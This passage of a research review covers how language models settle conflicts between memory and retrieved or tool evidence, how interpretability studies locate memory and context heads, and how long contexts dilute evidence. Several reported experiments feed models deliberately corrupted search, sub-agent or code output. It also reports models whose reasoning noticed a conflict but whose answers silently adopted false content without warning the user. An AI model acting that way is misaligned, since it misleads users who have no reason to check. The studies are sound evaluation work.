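By this definition, the four larger models did only slightly better than chance, and none strongly favored either its memory or the tool. But the printed formula for tool bias contains an error, and the text later describes both measures as shares of all outputs, so the exact values are doubtful.

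Cheng and colleagues also tried two kinds of prompt that had helped in earlier research. Vigilant prompting warns the model to look out for misinformation, and opinion-based prompting presents a piece of information as somebody's opinion. They lowered the average conflict rate only slightly, from 39.9% to 37.6% with vigilant prompting and 38.4% with opinion-based prompting, and the opinion-based prompt slightly raised GPT-4o's rate. Retrieving additional text lowered the average to 32.0%.

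The experiment shows that the prompts did not remove the conflicts, but it measures only how often the two answers differ, not how the prompts affected accuracy. A prompt could lower the conflict rate by making the model give the same wrong answer both times, or leave the rate unchanged while helping the model choose better between the two answers.

### Believing a tool that is wrong

Models also make the opposite mistake of giving up a correct answer because a tool returned a false one. Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models by corrupting their tools' output (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026).

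For web search, the models answered 418 questions from FreshQA, a set that labels each fact by how often it changes. The models wrote their own queries, but another model rewrote the real search results to support a wrong answer before returning them. The wrong answer was usually plausible, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. In another test, a sub-agent (a model that does part of the task) gave the models summaries corrupted with a false claim. In a third, the program that ran the models' code returned wrong numbers.

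The table gives averages in percent. Adoption is how often the model used the false content in its answer. Override is the same rate, but only for items the model answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code execution | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The adoption rate alone does not prove poor judgment. People give models a search tool because memory is often wrong, and a model that finds several results in agreement usually has good reason to believe them. Override is a stricter measure because it counts only cases where the model had the right answer and replaced it with a wrong one. But even overriding memory can be reasonable when the fact may have changed. For example, a model that remembers Chriss and reads about Lores should override its memory.

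Models replaced their remembered answers with corrupted tool results more than 50% of the time, even for facts that never change. All 14 models correctly answered without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading corrupted results.

Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false answers more often for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones, the reverse of the pattern Augenstein reported. The two results are hard to compare because Augenstein's group measured shifts in the probabilities of possible answers, while Yang's group counted final answers from newer models. Some of the false answers in Yang's study had also once been true, which makes them more believable for facts that change.

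Adoption of the false answer fell to 12.6% when the search results gave an absurd, unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. Larger models in the same family generally adopted false answers less often than smaller ones, though not with every tool. Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using a subset of the questions. These models adopted the plausible false answer about half the time and overrode correct answers in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases.

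How information reaches a model can strongly affect whether the model adopts it. In a comparison of six models, they adopted false numbers 40.2% of the time when the numbers came from a code tool and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them. When the tool was web search, the source made little difference. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call the tool, so the label "tool output" may not be the only cause.

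Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Yet in the code-tool runs that ended in such answers, the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time, and often included the correct value.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found the same gap between reasoning and answers in a test without tools. They took 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that all five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, usually answered correctly, then added a realistic document that argued for a wrong answer. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases and flagged the conflict in roughly a third of responses, perhaps more often than in the tool experiments because the prompt asked for a short justification.

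Luo and colleagues distinguish silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict, from flagged adoption, in which it points out the conflict but still follows the document. Silent adoption was more common, and it is worse for the user, who has no reason to check the answer. Models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer.

### Do stronger models defer less?

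In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found that more capable models questioned their tool less in one setting. Their agents sorted research papers into 40 subjects with the help of a graph neural network, a separate model trained on the citations between the papers. Among the Qwen2.5 models that could use the tool, average agreement with its prediction rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

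The tool was right only 71% of the time, even for papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly shared their subject. A separate 7-billion-parameter agent, which could look up the neighbours' subjects instead, was right 81% of the time. The agents with the graph model could also request a score that indicated when its prediction was likely to be wrong. But the largest agent made only one tool call in 83% of queries, and in those cases it accepted the prediction without checking the score.

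Deferring to the graph model was still better than answering alone. Without any tool, the agent's 7-billion-parameter model was right about 16% to 42% of the time, depending on the group of papers, compared with 30% to 71% for the graph model. The agent lost accuracy because it deferred just as much when the graph model was wrong.

The trend may not extend to current models. All the Qwen models in the test were small and from 2024, and two other models with about 7 billion parameters agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models were usually a little less likely to adopt false content. In the older T5 tests, larger models relied more on memory. So larger models are not reliably better at choosing between sources.

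### Telling good evidence from bad

The two failures call for opposite corrections. Making a model rely more on retrieved evidence reduces stale answers but leads it to repeat more false content from its sources, while making it rely more on memory has the opposite effect.

Some simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. Take only the conflicts in which either the evidence or the memory is right. Let p be the share in which the evidence is right, g the rate at which the model follows good evidence, and b the rate at which it follows bad evidence. Then

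accuracy = p × g + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If a prompt raises g and b by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. More compliance therefore helps when the evidence is right in more than half of conflicts and hurts when it is right in fewer than half. Raising g without raising b, or lowering b without lowering g, always helps. The aim should be to widen the gap between the two rates by getting the model to distinguish good evidence from bad. If the model always follows the evidence, its accuracy is p, so it can't be more accurate than the search engine.

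GPT-4o seems to have had a small gap, based on the figures from Cheng and colleagues. Taken at face value, its memory bias of 41.9% gives a g of 58.1%, and its tool bias gives a b of 41.7%.

Yang and colleagues tested six models with three prompts meant to improve this. One told the model to compare tool results with what it already knew, another to check doubtful results with further tool calls, and the third to report conflicts to the user. The table shows the results for web search in percent.

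| Prompt | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption of false results |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Compare with own knowledge | 90.9 | 67.6 |
| Verify with more calls | 94.2 | 70.0 |
| Disclose conflicts | 93.3 | 72.0 |

The comparison prompt reduced adoption of false results the most, by 7.8 points, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct ones. When the results were correct, accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Even if every prevented adoption became a right answer, the prompt would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of searches returned false results, which seems high for an ordinary search engine.

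The verification prompt reduced adoption by less, but it did not lower accuracy in search. It may do better in practice, where a model could find an independent source. In this test, every further search also returned corrupted results.

Labeling search results as low in reliability had a small effect, reducing adoption from 75.4% to 70.3% when the prompt told the models to take the labels into account. Further training on examples of good and bad results gave limited gains, and some training methods made the models worse.

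Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, got larger improvements by changing the prompt. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions with altered context. The model answered 63.0% correctly with a standard prompt, and 73.5% when told to use the context but override it where it contradicted established facts. Accuracy reached 78.1% when the prompt had the model write down the context's answer and its own, compare them, and examine the claim behind any conflict.

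Without the context, the model was right only 44.7% of the time, so even altered context helped more than it hurt. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced the alterations itself, which may have affected the size of the gains. On three Claude models, the comparison method added 2.2 to 4.6 points over standard prompting.

The gains depended on the type of error in the context. When the error was a swapped name, accuracy rose from 58.4% with the standard prompt to 79.3% with the instruction and 88.0% with the written comparison. When it was a shift in time, accuracy under the same three conditions was 68.8%, 70.0% and 71.3%, too close to tell apart. Questions like the one about PayPal also depend on time. Chriss and Lores were both chief executive at different times, so checking a name against established facts does not show which one is current.

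## What happens inside the model when evidence loses

When a model has the right page in its context and still gives the old answer, the output does not show why. Researchers look inside the network by reading the intermediate states the model computes before it answers, and by altering parts of the network to see whether the answer changes. Reading the states can show that a pattern accompanies errors, but researchers have to alter a component to show that it helps cause them.

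### Layers, heads and the logit lens

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token in the context, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the state at each position separately. For a given token, the state x after layer ℓ is

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

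where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its feed-forward block. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 48 layers and 1,200 heads.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability. The logit lens applies the same conversion at an earlier layer to show which answer would score highest if the model stopped there.

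### Layer readings for one footballer

To study such cases, Walters and colleagues applied the logit lens to three open-weight models on questions about athletes who had changed clubs.

One of the athletes was Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. The researchers wrote two prompts about him. Both began with the date and a short fact sheet, presented as what the model knew about Gordon, that listed Newcastle as his club. One of the prompts also included his current Wikipedia page, which listed Barcelona. Both ended with "Anthony Gordon plays for", and at that point the researchers read every layer's scores for the two clubs.

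In qwen3-8b, just before the final layer, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered Barcelona. On the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle. Barcelona's score still rose, but Newcastle's did not fall far enough for Barcelona to overtake it.

The table shows the average change in each club's score over the upper third of the layers when the researchers added the page. Scores are comparable only within a model.

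| Model and outcome | Cases | New club | Old club |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8b, gave new club | 40 | +9.46 | −7.39 |
| qwen3-8b, gave old club | 13 | +3.42 | −2.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gave new club | 23 | +2.34 | −2.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b, gave old club | 34 | +0.92 | −0.81 |
| gemma-4-31b, gave new club | 62 | +19.03 | −21.19 |
| gemma-4-31b, gave old club | 9 | +5.67 | −0.48 |

When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club typically ranked higher early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end. When gemma-4-31b failed, the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

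Walters and colleagues conclude that when a model fails, the page promotes the new answer but does not suppress the old one enough. This describes gemma-4-31b well, since the old club's score barely moved. For the other two models, the logit lens shows both effects at 33% to 39% of their size in successful cases, so the page had less effect overall. A second method, the Jacobian lens, supports the conclusion better. It shows that in gpt-oss-20b's failures, promotion was about half its usual size and suppression about a sixth.

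These readings don't show that the old club came from the model's memory, because the fact sheet also named it and the model could have copied it from the prompt. gpt-oss-20b repeated the old club in 34 of 57 cases here, but endorsed only one of 50 outdated claims when it had the page without a fact sheet, so the fact sheet may have had a large effect. The method is also approximate. The researchers tracked only the first tokens of each club's name, and in a third to a half of replies the model began its answer with some other token. Just before the final layer, the lens's reading matched the model's actual answer about 85% of the time.

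Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, took similar readings from 31 models with a simpler conflict. For example, a prompt said that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. In every model family, the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

The model may settle the conflict earlier than the logit lens shows, because early layers may represent the answers in a form that the lens cannot decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, but an improved version of the method did.

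### Copying heads and feed-forward blocks

Some attention heads, known as copying heads, carry information from an earlier token to the current position. Feed-forward blocks store much of a model's factual knowledge. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model departs from a correct document when copied information gets lost and late feed-forward blocks add too much stored knowledge.

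Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using responses that annotators had checked against their source documents. They gave every response two kinds of score:

- **Use of context.** For each head, they took the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar those tokens' final states were to the state of the token the model was writing.
- **Use of memory.** For each feed-forward block, they applied the logit lens before and after the block and measured how far the predictions moved.

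The context score was higher in faithful responses for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41). In the later layers, memory scores were higher in unfaithful responses.

All of this evidence is correlational. The memory score is also a loose measure, because it counts any change a feed-forward block makes to the predictions, including changes that come from processing the document.

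The researchers then added noise to the attention of copying heads and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Both changes had a significantly larger effect on how likely the model was to produce the faithful responses than the same changes to other heads and blocks. This shows that these components matter when the model answers faithfully, but not that they caused the unfaithful responses. Jeripity Venkata therefore goes too far in describing both parts of the account as causally validated.

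Sun and colleagues also concluded that the heads usually attend to the right material but the model loses the information afterwards. Adding noise to a head's attention changes which tokens the head draws on, so it cannot test whether this later loss occurs.

A more direct test strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks whenever the scores predicted an unfaithful statement. GPT-4o compared the resulting responses with the original model's and judged unfaithful statements somewhat less common in the new ones. When used together to detect such statements, the scores reached 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the best existing method. The two scores are therefore related to these failures but leave much about them unexplained.

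### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, relied more on interventions and located the conflict in the attention heads. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, another older model, prompts that made a claim such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for France's capital. They used only countries whose capitals the models knew.

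They first switched off groups of components and found that early feed-forward blocks and attention in the middle and late layers mattered to the answer. They then blocked attention from the last position, where the model produces its answer, to particular words. When GPT-2 XL was answering from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely. Blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely, which suggests that the model recalls the capital partly through the country's name.

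Jin and colleagues traced these two routes to separate attention heads in the middle and late layers. Memory heads supply the remembered answer, and context heads copy the one in the text. To find them, they ran the model once with the original prompt and once with the false capital replaced by a placeholder. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, held the other heads fixed, and measured how much the answer shifted.

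Across eight models, switching off the heads that favored the text raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off the heads that favored memory raised the average share of answers taken from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. When the false statement was rewritten as a longer document, Llama-2-7B followed it only 4.0% of the time. Instructing the model to use the document did not help, but switching off the heads that favored memory raised the figure to 73.4%.

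The researchers also gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with the true capital and one with a false capital. The model answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time, and in those cases it copied the answer from the supporting sentence instead of recalling it through the country's name. This may help explain why the models Xie and colleagues tested kept a remembered answer more often when one of the passages supported it.

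These results are hard to reconcile with part of Sun and colleagues' account. In their account, late feed-forward blocks inject remembered facts in Llama-2-7B, but switching off the late blocks in GPT-2 XL had little or no effect on the answer. The tests differ, though. Removing a block shows whether the model needs its usual contribution, while amplifying it shows whether too much does harm. Jin and colleagues also studied one-word answers in older models, while Sun and colleagues studied full responses, including summaries.

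### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that whether a head acts as a "memory head" or a "context head" depends on the prompt. They asked Gemma-2b about capitals and presented a false capital either in a single sentence or in a fluent passage with supporting detail.

When the evidence was a single sentence, removing any one of four attention heads raised the probability of the false capital by 11 to 18 percentage points, more than removing any other head did. When the evidence was a fluent passage, removing two of those four heads lowered that probability instead, by 13 and 17 points. Both tests used the same kind of question and false answer, and differed only in the form of the evidence.

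Larger components were no more consistent. The researchers looked for parts whose removal made the remembered answer more likely under all three conditions: no conflict, a false sentence and a fluent false passage. None of Gemma-2b's 26 layers met this test as a whole, but one feed-forward block and the attention in six layers did.

Helpful interventions could also partly cancel out when combined. With the fluent passage, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing an early head alters the input to later heads, and so changes what those heads do.

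This is causal evidence against fixes that target a few heads identified using one kind of prompt. Real search results mix snippets, full pages and several formats, so a head that favors evidence in one kind of result may work against it in another. The models' behavior is just as sensitive to wording. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only how the prompt asked for the capital shifted reliance on memory by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B.

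Li and colleagues offer a more robust method. It selects heads that help in every type of conflict, runs the model once to record their outputs, then runs it again with scaled copies of those outputs added. This beat head removal in most of their tests. But like head removal, it pushes the model toward whichever source the operator chooses and does not help the model tell good evidence from bad.

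*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that swapping internal states between runs shows that those states have a causal effect in one particular set-up, but doesn't reveal the model's whole method. Interventions can also work better on artificial conflicts than on real ones. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studied contradictory facts stored within a model's memory, interventions flipped 58.6% of Qwen3-4B's answers in synthetic conflicts but only 27.4% in real ones.

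### Training a model to remember less

If memory competes with evidence, a model that has memorized less should use evidence better. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowledgeless Language Models* by changing the training data.

They used a program to find names of people, places, organizations, products and events, and replaced each one with a placeholder such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, but the numbering restarted in the next, so the model could not learn lasting facts about anyone. They left dates and numbers unchanged. An article about PayPal would still show that one person replaced another as chief executive on 1 March, but not who they were.

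The researchers trained pairs of small models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters. The two models in a pair had the same design and amount of training, but one read the original text and the other the anonymized version. The researchers then fine-tuned both on each task. A program replaced the names in the question and evidence with placeholders before the knowledgeless model read them, then restored the names in its answer.

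The table compares one pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text. LAMA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA are sets of factual questions. Figures are percentages.

| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| LAMA, evidence supplied | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD, evidence supplied | 47.7 | 53.8 |
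| Natural Questions, five retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, five retrieved passages | 52.8 | 63.4 |

The knowledgeless model lost almost all of its ability to answer without evidence, and did better whenever it had evidence. On Natural Questions with retrieved passages, it declined to answer 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the standard model. When search was optional, it searched for 56% of those questions, compared with 41% for the standard model, and gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% compared with 21.5%).

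The effect grew as Cohen and colleagues masked more of the names that the program found. Average closed-book accuracy was 34.1% with no names masked, 20.9% with half masked, 9.0% with three quarters masked and 2.9% with all masked. Accuracy with evidence rose at each step, but only the direction is reliable, because the averages they report for it do not match the individual scores elsewhere in the paper.

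The researchers changed the training and measured the result, so this is experimental evidence. It is consistent with the idea that the model's memory competes with retrieved evidence, but there are reasons to doubt that less competition explains the whole gain.

In one control, the researchers swapped each name for a random name of the same type. This should also have kept the model from learning true facts about people and places, but accuracy on Natural Questions with retrieved passages rose only from 35.7% to 38.1%. The random names may have taught the model false facts or made documents harder to follow. The placeholders may also make copying easier. Each is a single token labeled with its type, so when a question asks for a person, the model can find a PERSON token and copy it. Cohen and colleagues do not report how a standard model performs with the same placeholders.

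The knowledgeless model also improved by 5.5 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where remembered names should matter little. None of the tests measured how the models handle evidence that contradicts what they remember, the situation the competition account describes.

The design has clear drawbacks. A model that stores almost no information about named people and places depends on its search engine, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a standard model may do better when retrieval fails or good evidence is unavailable. The design would also be poorly suited to tasks that combine a recent fact with background knowledge, such as the analysis of PayPal's strategy. The placeholders add errors too, because the program missed 10% to 13% of names and usually treated "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" as different people. The largest training run used 20 billion tokens,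 compared with a reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, so it is unknown whether the gains would hold at the scale of current models.

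## How long contexts weaken evidence the model can still quote

Surrounding text, like the model's memory, can reduce the effect of retrieved evidence. A search agent's context often holds tens of thousands of tokens of tool output.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems without changing the information needed to solve them. Each prompt began with the evidence and ended with the question, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In separate calls, the researchers asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word.

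The models tested are now old. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly when essays lengthened the context to 30,000 tokens, the same number as without the essays. But its accuracy on the 1,000 problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

### What the controls rule out

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays to find out why accuracy fell:

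- **Whitespace between the evidence and the question.** Blank space has no meaning, so any remaining drop cannot come from the content of the essays.
- **Whitespace before the evidence.** The evidence now sits directly before the question, so the distance between them stays the same as the prompt grows.
- **Masked filler.** The software blocks all attention to the filler but keeps the position numbers of the other tokens as if it were visible. The filler can no longer distract the model.

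The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler. MMLU is the multiple-choice test, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. In the last task, the model adds up three of 50 listed numbers.

| Filler | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, between | 24.2 | 12.3 | 47.6 | 85.0 |
| Whitespace, between | 20.2 | 7.0 | 31.7 | 48.0 |
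| Whitespace, before the evidence | 19.4 | 7.1 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Masked, between | 21.1 | 19.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On MMLU, the four losses are close together, which supports the claim in the paper's title that length alone does the harm. On the sums, however, replacing essays with whitespace removed almost half of the loss, and moving the evidence next to the question removed more than half of the rest. Content and distance mattered a good deal on that task, on top of any effect of length.

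The closed models of the time usually lost much less. With whitespace as padding, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K, and Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its score fell well below chance, so it may often have failed to answer in the required form. Du and colleagues did not test whether these models could still copy the evidence.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes the masking control. Masking filler leaves a gap of thousands of positions, which never occurs in training. Liu hid a four-digit code in a long text and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for it. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, the model found the code 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. The visible filler made the context just as long without this loss,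 so the loss must come from the masking.

Whitespace can also lower accuracy much more than neutral text does. On MMLU, the same small model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with as much whitespace. This weakens two of the three controls, but it does not explain why the essays hurt performance. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, so length may still harm reasoning at 30,000 tokens.

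Liu argues that competing statements cause most of the lost accuracy when a model has to find a fact. When the filler sentences had the same form as the evidence, accuracy at 8,000 tokens and above fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the loss came from sentences that gave a different code for the same item. But the prompt didn't mark any code as correct, so the model could only guess. In shorter contexts, where some prompts had no such conflict, similar sentences about other items reduced accuracy only slightly.

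Newer models can also confuse a task with the text around it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a mathematics problem either at the end of a long prompt or in the middle of similar problems. When the other problems came with worked solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 did about equally well in both positions, even at 64,000 tokens. When they had no answers, these three models and a fourth new one scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end. Each condition had only 50 problems. Losing track of which question to answer is also a different failure from neglecting evidence.

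Longer prompts may also lead models to reason less. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts shortened it by 50%. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

### Measuring how much evidence changes a judgment

Accuracy changes only when evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft from August 2026, uses a finer measure. The researchers condensed the annual reports of twelve US companies into one short filing each. For each company, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk with exact figures, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They then asked a model whether to buy, hold or sell, and read the probability of "sell" directly from its output.

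Decision influence is how much the judgment changes when the disclosure is present instead of neutral text. For a context of length ℓ,

influence(ℓ) = J(T, ℓ) − [J(N₁, ℓ) + J(N₂, ℓ) + … + J(N₅, ℓ)] / 5

where J is the probability of "sell", T is the filing with the disclosure, and N₁ to N₅ are copies of the filing in which five different neutral paragraphs of the same length take its place. Any single replacement has some effect of its own, and averaging over five reduces it.

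The researchers lengthened the context from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. If they had compared a short excerpt with the company's full report instead, the extra facts about the company might reasonably have led a careful analyst to give one risk less weight. Unrelated text leaves the relevant information unchanged, so it gives no such reason for the risk's influence to change.

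The measure also needs a noise floor, because swapping any paragraph shifts a model's output slightly. The researchers inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company in the same place and measured their influence the same way. A disclosure's influence counts as detectable only if it exceeds the typical influence of these paragraphs.

### Influence falls while quotation holds

Most of the work used the 9-billion-parameter base model of Qwen3.5, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. The disclosure raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points at 2,000 tokens and by 0.4 points at 128,000. The 0.4-point effect is narrowly distinguishable from zero, but irrelevant paragraphs, which set the noise floor, had effects just as large. Without that comparison, it would look like a small remaining influence.

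In separate calls, the researchers asked the model what the filing disclosed about the risk. The model's answers gave the facts correctly for all twelve companies at every length, and never included them when the disclosure was absent.

The table shows the influence on the probability of "sell" for five open-weight models, with the unrelated text placed before the filing.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
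|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | +0.032 | +0.005 | +0.001 | +0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.016 | +0.009 | +0.005 | −0.006 |
| gemma-4-12B | +0.047 | +0.018 | −0.012 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.105 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, post-trained | −0.018 | −0.051 | −0.047 | −0.030 |

The 27-billion-parameter model kept about a third of its influence at 128,000 tokens, roughly what the smaller base model had at 2,000. Most of the loss happened by 8,000 tokens, which a search agent can exceed by opening a single page.

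The last row, for the post-trained 9B model, does not fit the pattern. The bad news made this model less likely to answer "sell" when the unrelated text came before the filing, and slightly more likely when the unrelated text came after. The researchers have no explanation. At 2,000 tokens, the model separated mild from severe risks more widely than any other model they tested, so it was not simply insensitive to risk. Post-training evidently changed how the model responds to a disclosure, and most people use post-trained models.

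The evidence is weaker for more capable commercial models. The researchers could not read output probabilities from qwen3.8-max, Alibaba's commercial model, so they asked it to estimate the chance that the company would default within a year. The disclosure raised that estimate by 6.06 percentage points at 2,000 tokens and by 3.15 at 128,000. Averaged across both placements of the unrelated text, this effect fell by 2.47 points, but the change varied so much between the twelve companies that it could easily be chance (p = 0.199). This test does not establish that qwen3.8-max fits the abstract's claim that more capable models "postpone but do not eliminate the gap".

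Part of the decline in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper commercial model, came from failing to find the disclosure. It stated the facts correctly for all twelve companies at 2,000 tokens of context, but for only seven at 128,000.

The researchers also tested disclosures that companies had written themselves. They removed one from each of twenty real annual reports and compared the models' judgments with and without it. In an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised Qwen3.5-27B's probability of "sell" by 0.037, though the margin of error narrowly included zero. In the full report its effect was 0.000, even though the model could still identify the facts in all twenty. This test is closer to real use, but the full reports also contained other information about the company, which could have justified some of the difference. The 9B base model did not respond to the real disclosures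 even in the excerpts.

### Ranking risks without weighing them

A model could lose track of a risk entirely, or detect it but give it too little weight. To distinguish these failures, the researchers wrote seven versions of each disclosure, ranging in severity from almost harmless to near default.

The 9B base model's average probability of "sell" rose by 0.23 from the mildest version to the most severe at 2,000 tokens, but by only 0.04 at 128,000 tokens. Its ranking of the versions held up better. In comparisons between two versions of different severity, the model gave the worse one a higher probability of "sell" 93% of the time in short contexts and 79% in long ones (chance is 50%). In long contexts, it could still usually tell which risk was worse, but it judged a company close to default almost the same as a healthy one.

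qwen3.8-max kept most of its range. Its estimated chance of default rose by 35.8 points across the seven versions in short contexts and by 31.5 in long ones. For this model, at least, the flattening was mild.

These tests cannot show how much a disclosure should matter, because there is no correct probability of "sell" to compare with. A larger influence is therefore not necessarily a better judgment. But the facts about the company were identical at every length, so a model that gives them eight times as much weight in a short context as in a long one must be weighing them wrongly in at least one of the two contexts.

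The scale of the measure may also exaggerate the decline. The unrelated text made the models rate the companies somewhat more favorably. Subtracting the neutral average removes that general shift, but when the probability of "sell" is already low, evidence of the same strength moves it by fewer points. This could explain some of the narrower range, but not why the ranking also got worse.

### Total length and distance from the question

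Adding text makes the context longer and can also push the evidence further from the question. The researchers separated these effects by putting different proportions of the same unrelated text before and after the filing.

In an 8,000-token context, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question changed its influence by less than 0.0001. Lengthening the context to 32,000 tokens while keeping the disclosure 1,000 tokens before the question lowered its influence by 0.008. In contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the disclosure had no detectable influence at any distance, even within 1,000 tokens of the question.

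This suggests that total length is the cause, but the test of distance was not very precise. At 8,000 tokens, the disclosure's remaining influence was 0.007. The margin of error for the effect of distance ran from −0.007 to +0.009, so that effect could have been as large as all the remaining influence. Du and colleagues found mixed results on distance. Moving the evidence next to the question barely helped on MMLU but helped a great deal on programming and sums.

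The kind of added text also matters, at least for some models. When it was other companies' risk disclosures, the influence on qwen3.8-max at 2,000 tokens was 3.7 points instead of 5.5, and at 8,000 tokens it was negative. The 9B base model showed no such difference. Search results resemble the risk disclosures more than the text added in the main condition, since they usually cover the same subject and often the same people.

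### Two routes from the passage to the judgment

The researchers examined the 9B base model's internals to find where the disclosure lost its influence. At the disclosure's own tokens, the hidden states represented the risk about as clearly in a 128,000-token context as in a 2,000-token one. At the last position, where the model forms its judgment, the researchers found nothing specific to the disclosure at any length, even at 2,000 tokens, where the disclosure clearly had an effect. Their tools detect only some kinds of content, but the result suggests that the model draws on information it stored earlier.

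Qwen3.5 is a hybrid model that stores the text it has read in two ways. Some of its layers use ordinary attention, which keeps an entry for every earlier token and can look back at any of them. The others compress all the text so far into a fixed-size state, which they update with each new token. Because the state doesn't grow, longer documents have to fit into the same space.

To test the running summary, the researchers took pairs of 2,000-token filings that differed in only one paragraph, which was the disclosure in one filing and neutral text in the other. They processed both filings up to the end of that paragraph, combined the attention entries from one with the running summary from the other, and let the model process the rest of the document.

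When the attention entries came from the filing with the disclosure and the summary came from the neutral one, 65% of the influence disappeared, although the model could still attend to the disclosure. In the reverse case, the model could not attend to the disclosure, but the transplanted summary recreated 44% of the influence. Both effects appeared in ten of the twelve companies.

Swapping summaries between two neutral filings also changed the judgment, by about a third as much as the first transplant and half as much as the second. These changes had no consistent direction, so they make the percentages less exact but don't account for the effects.

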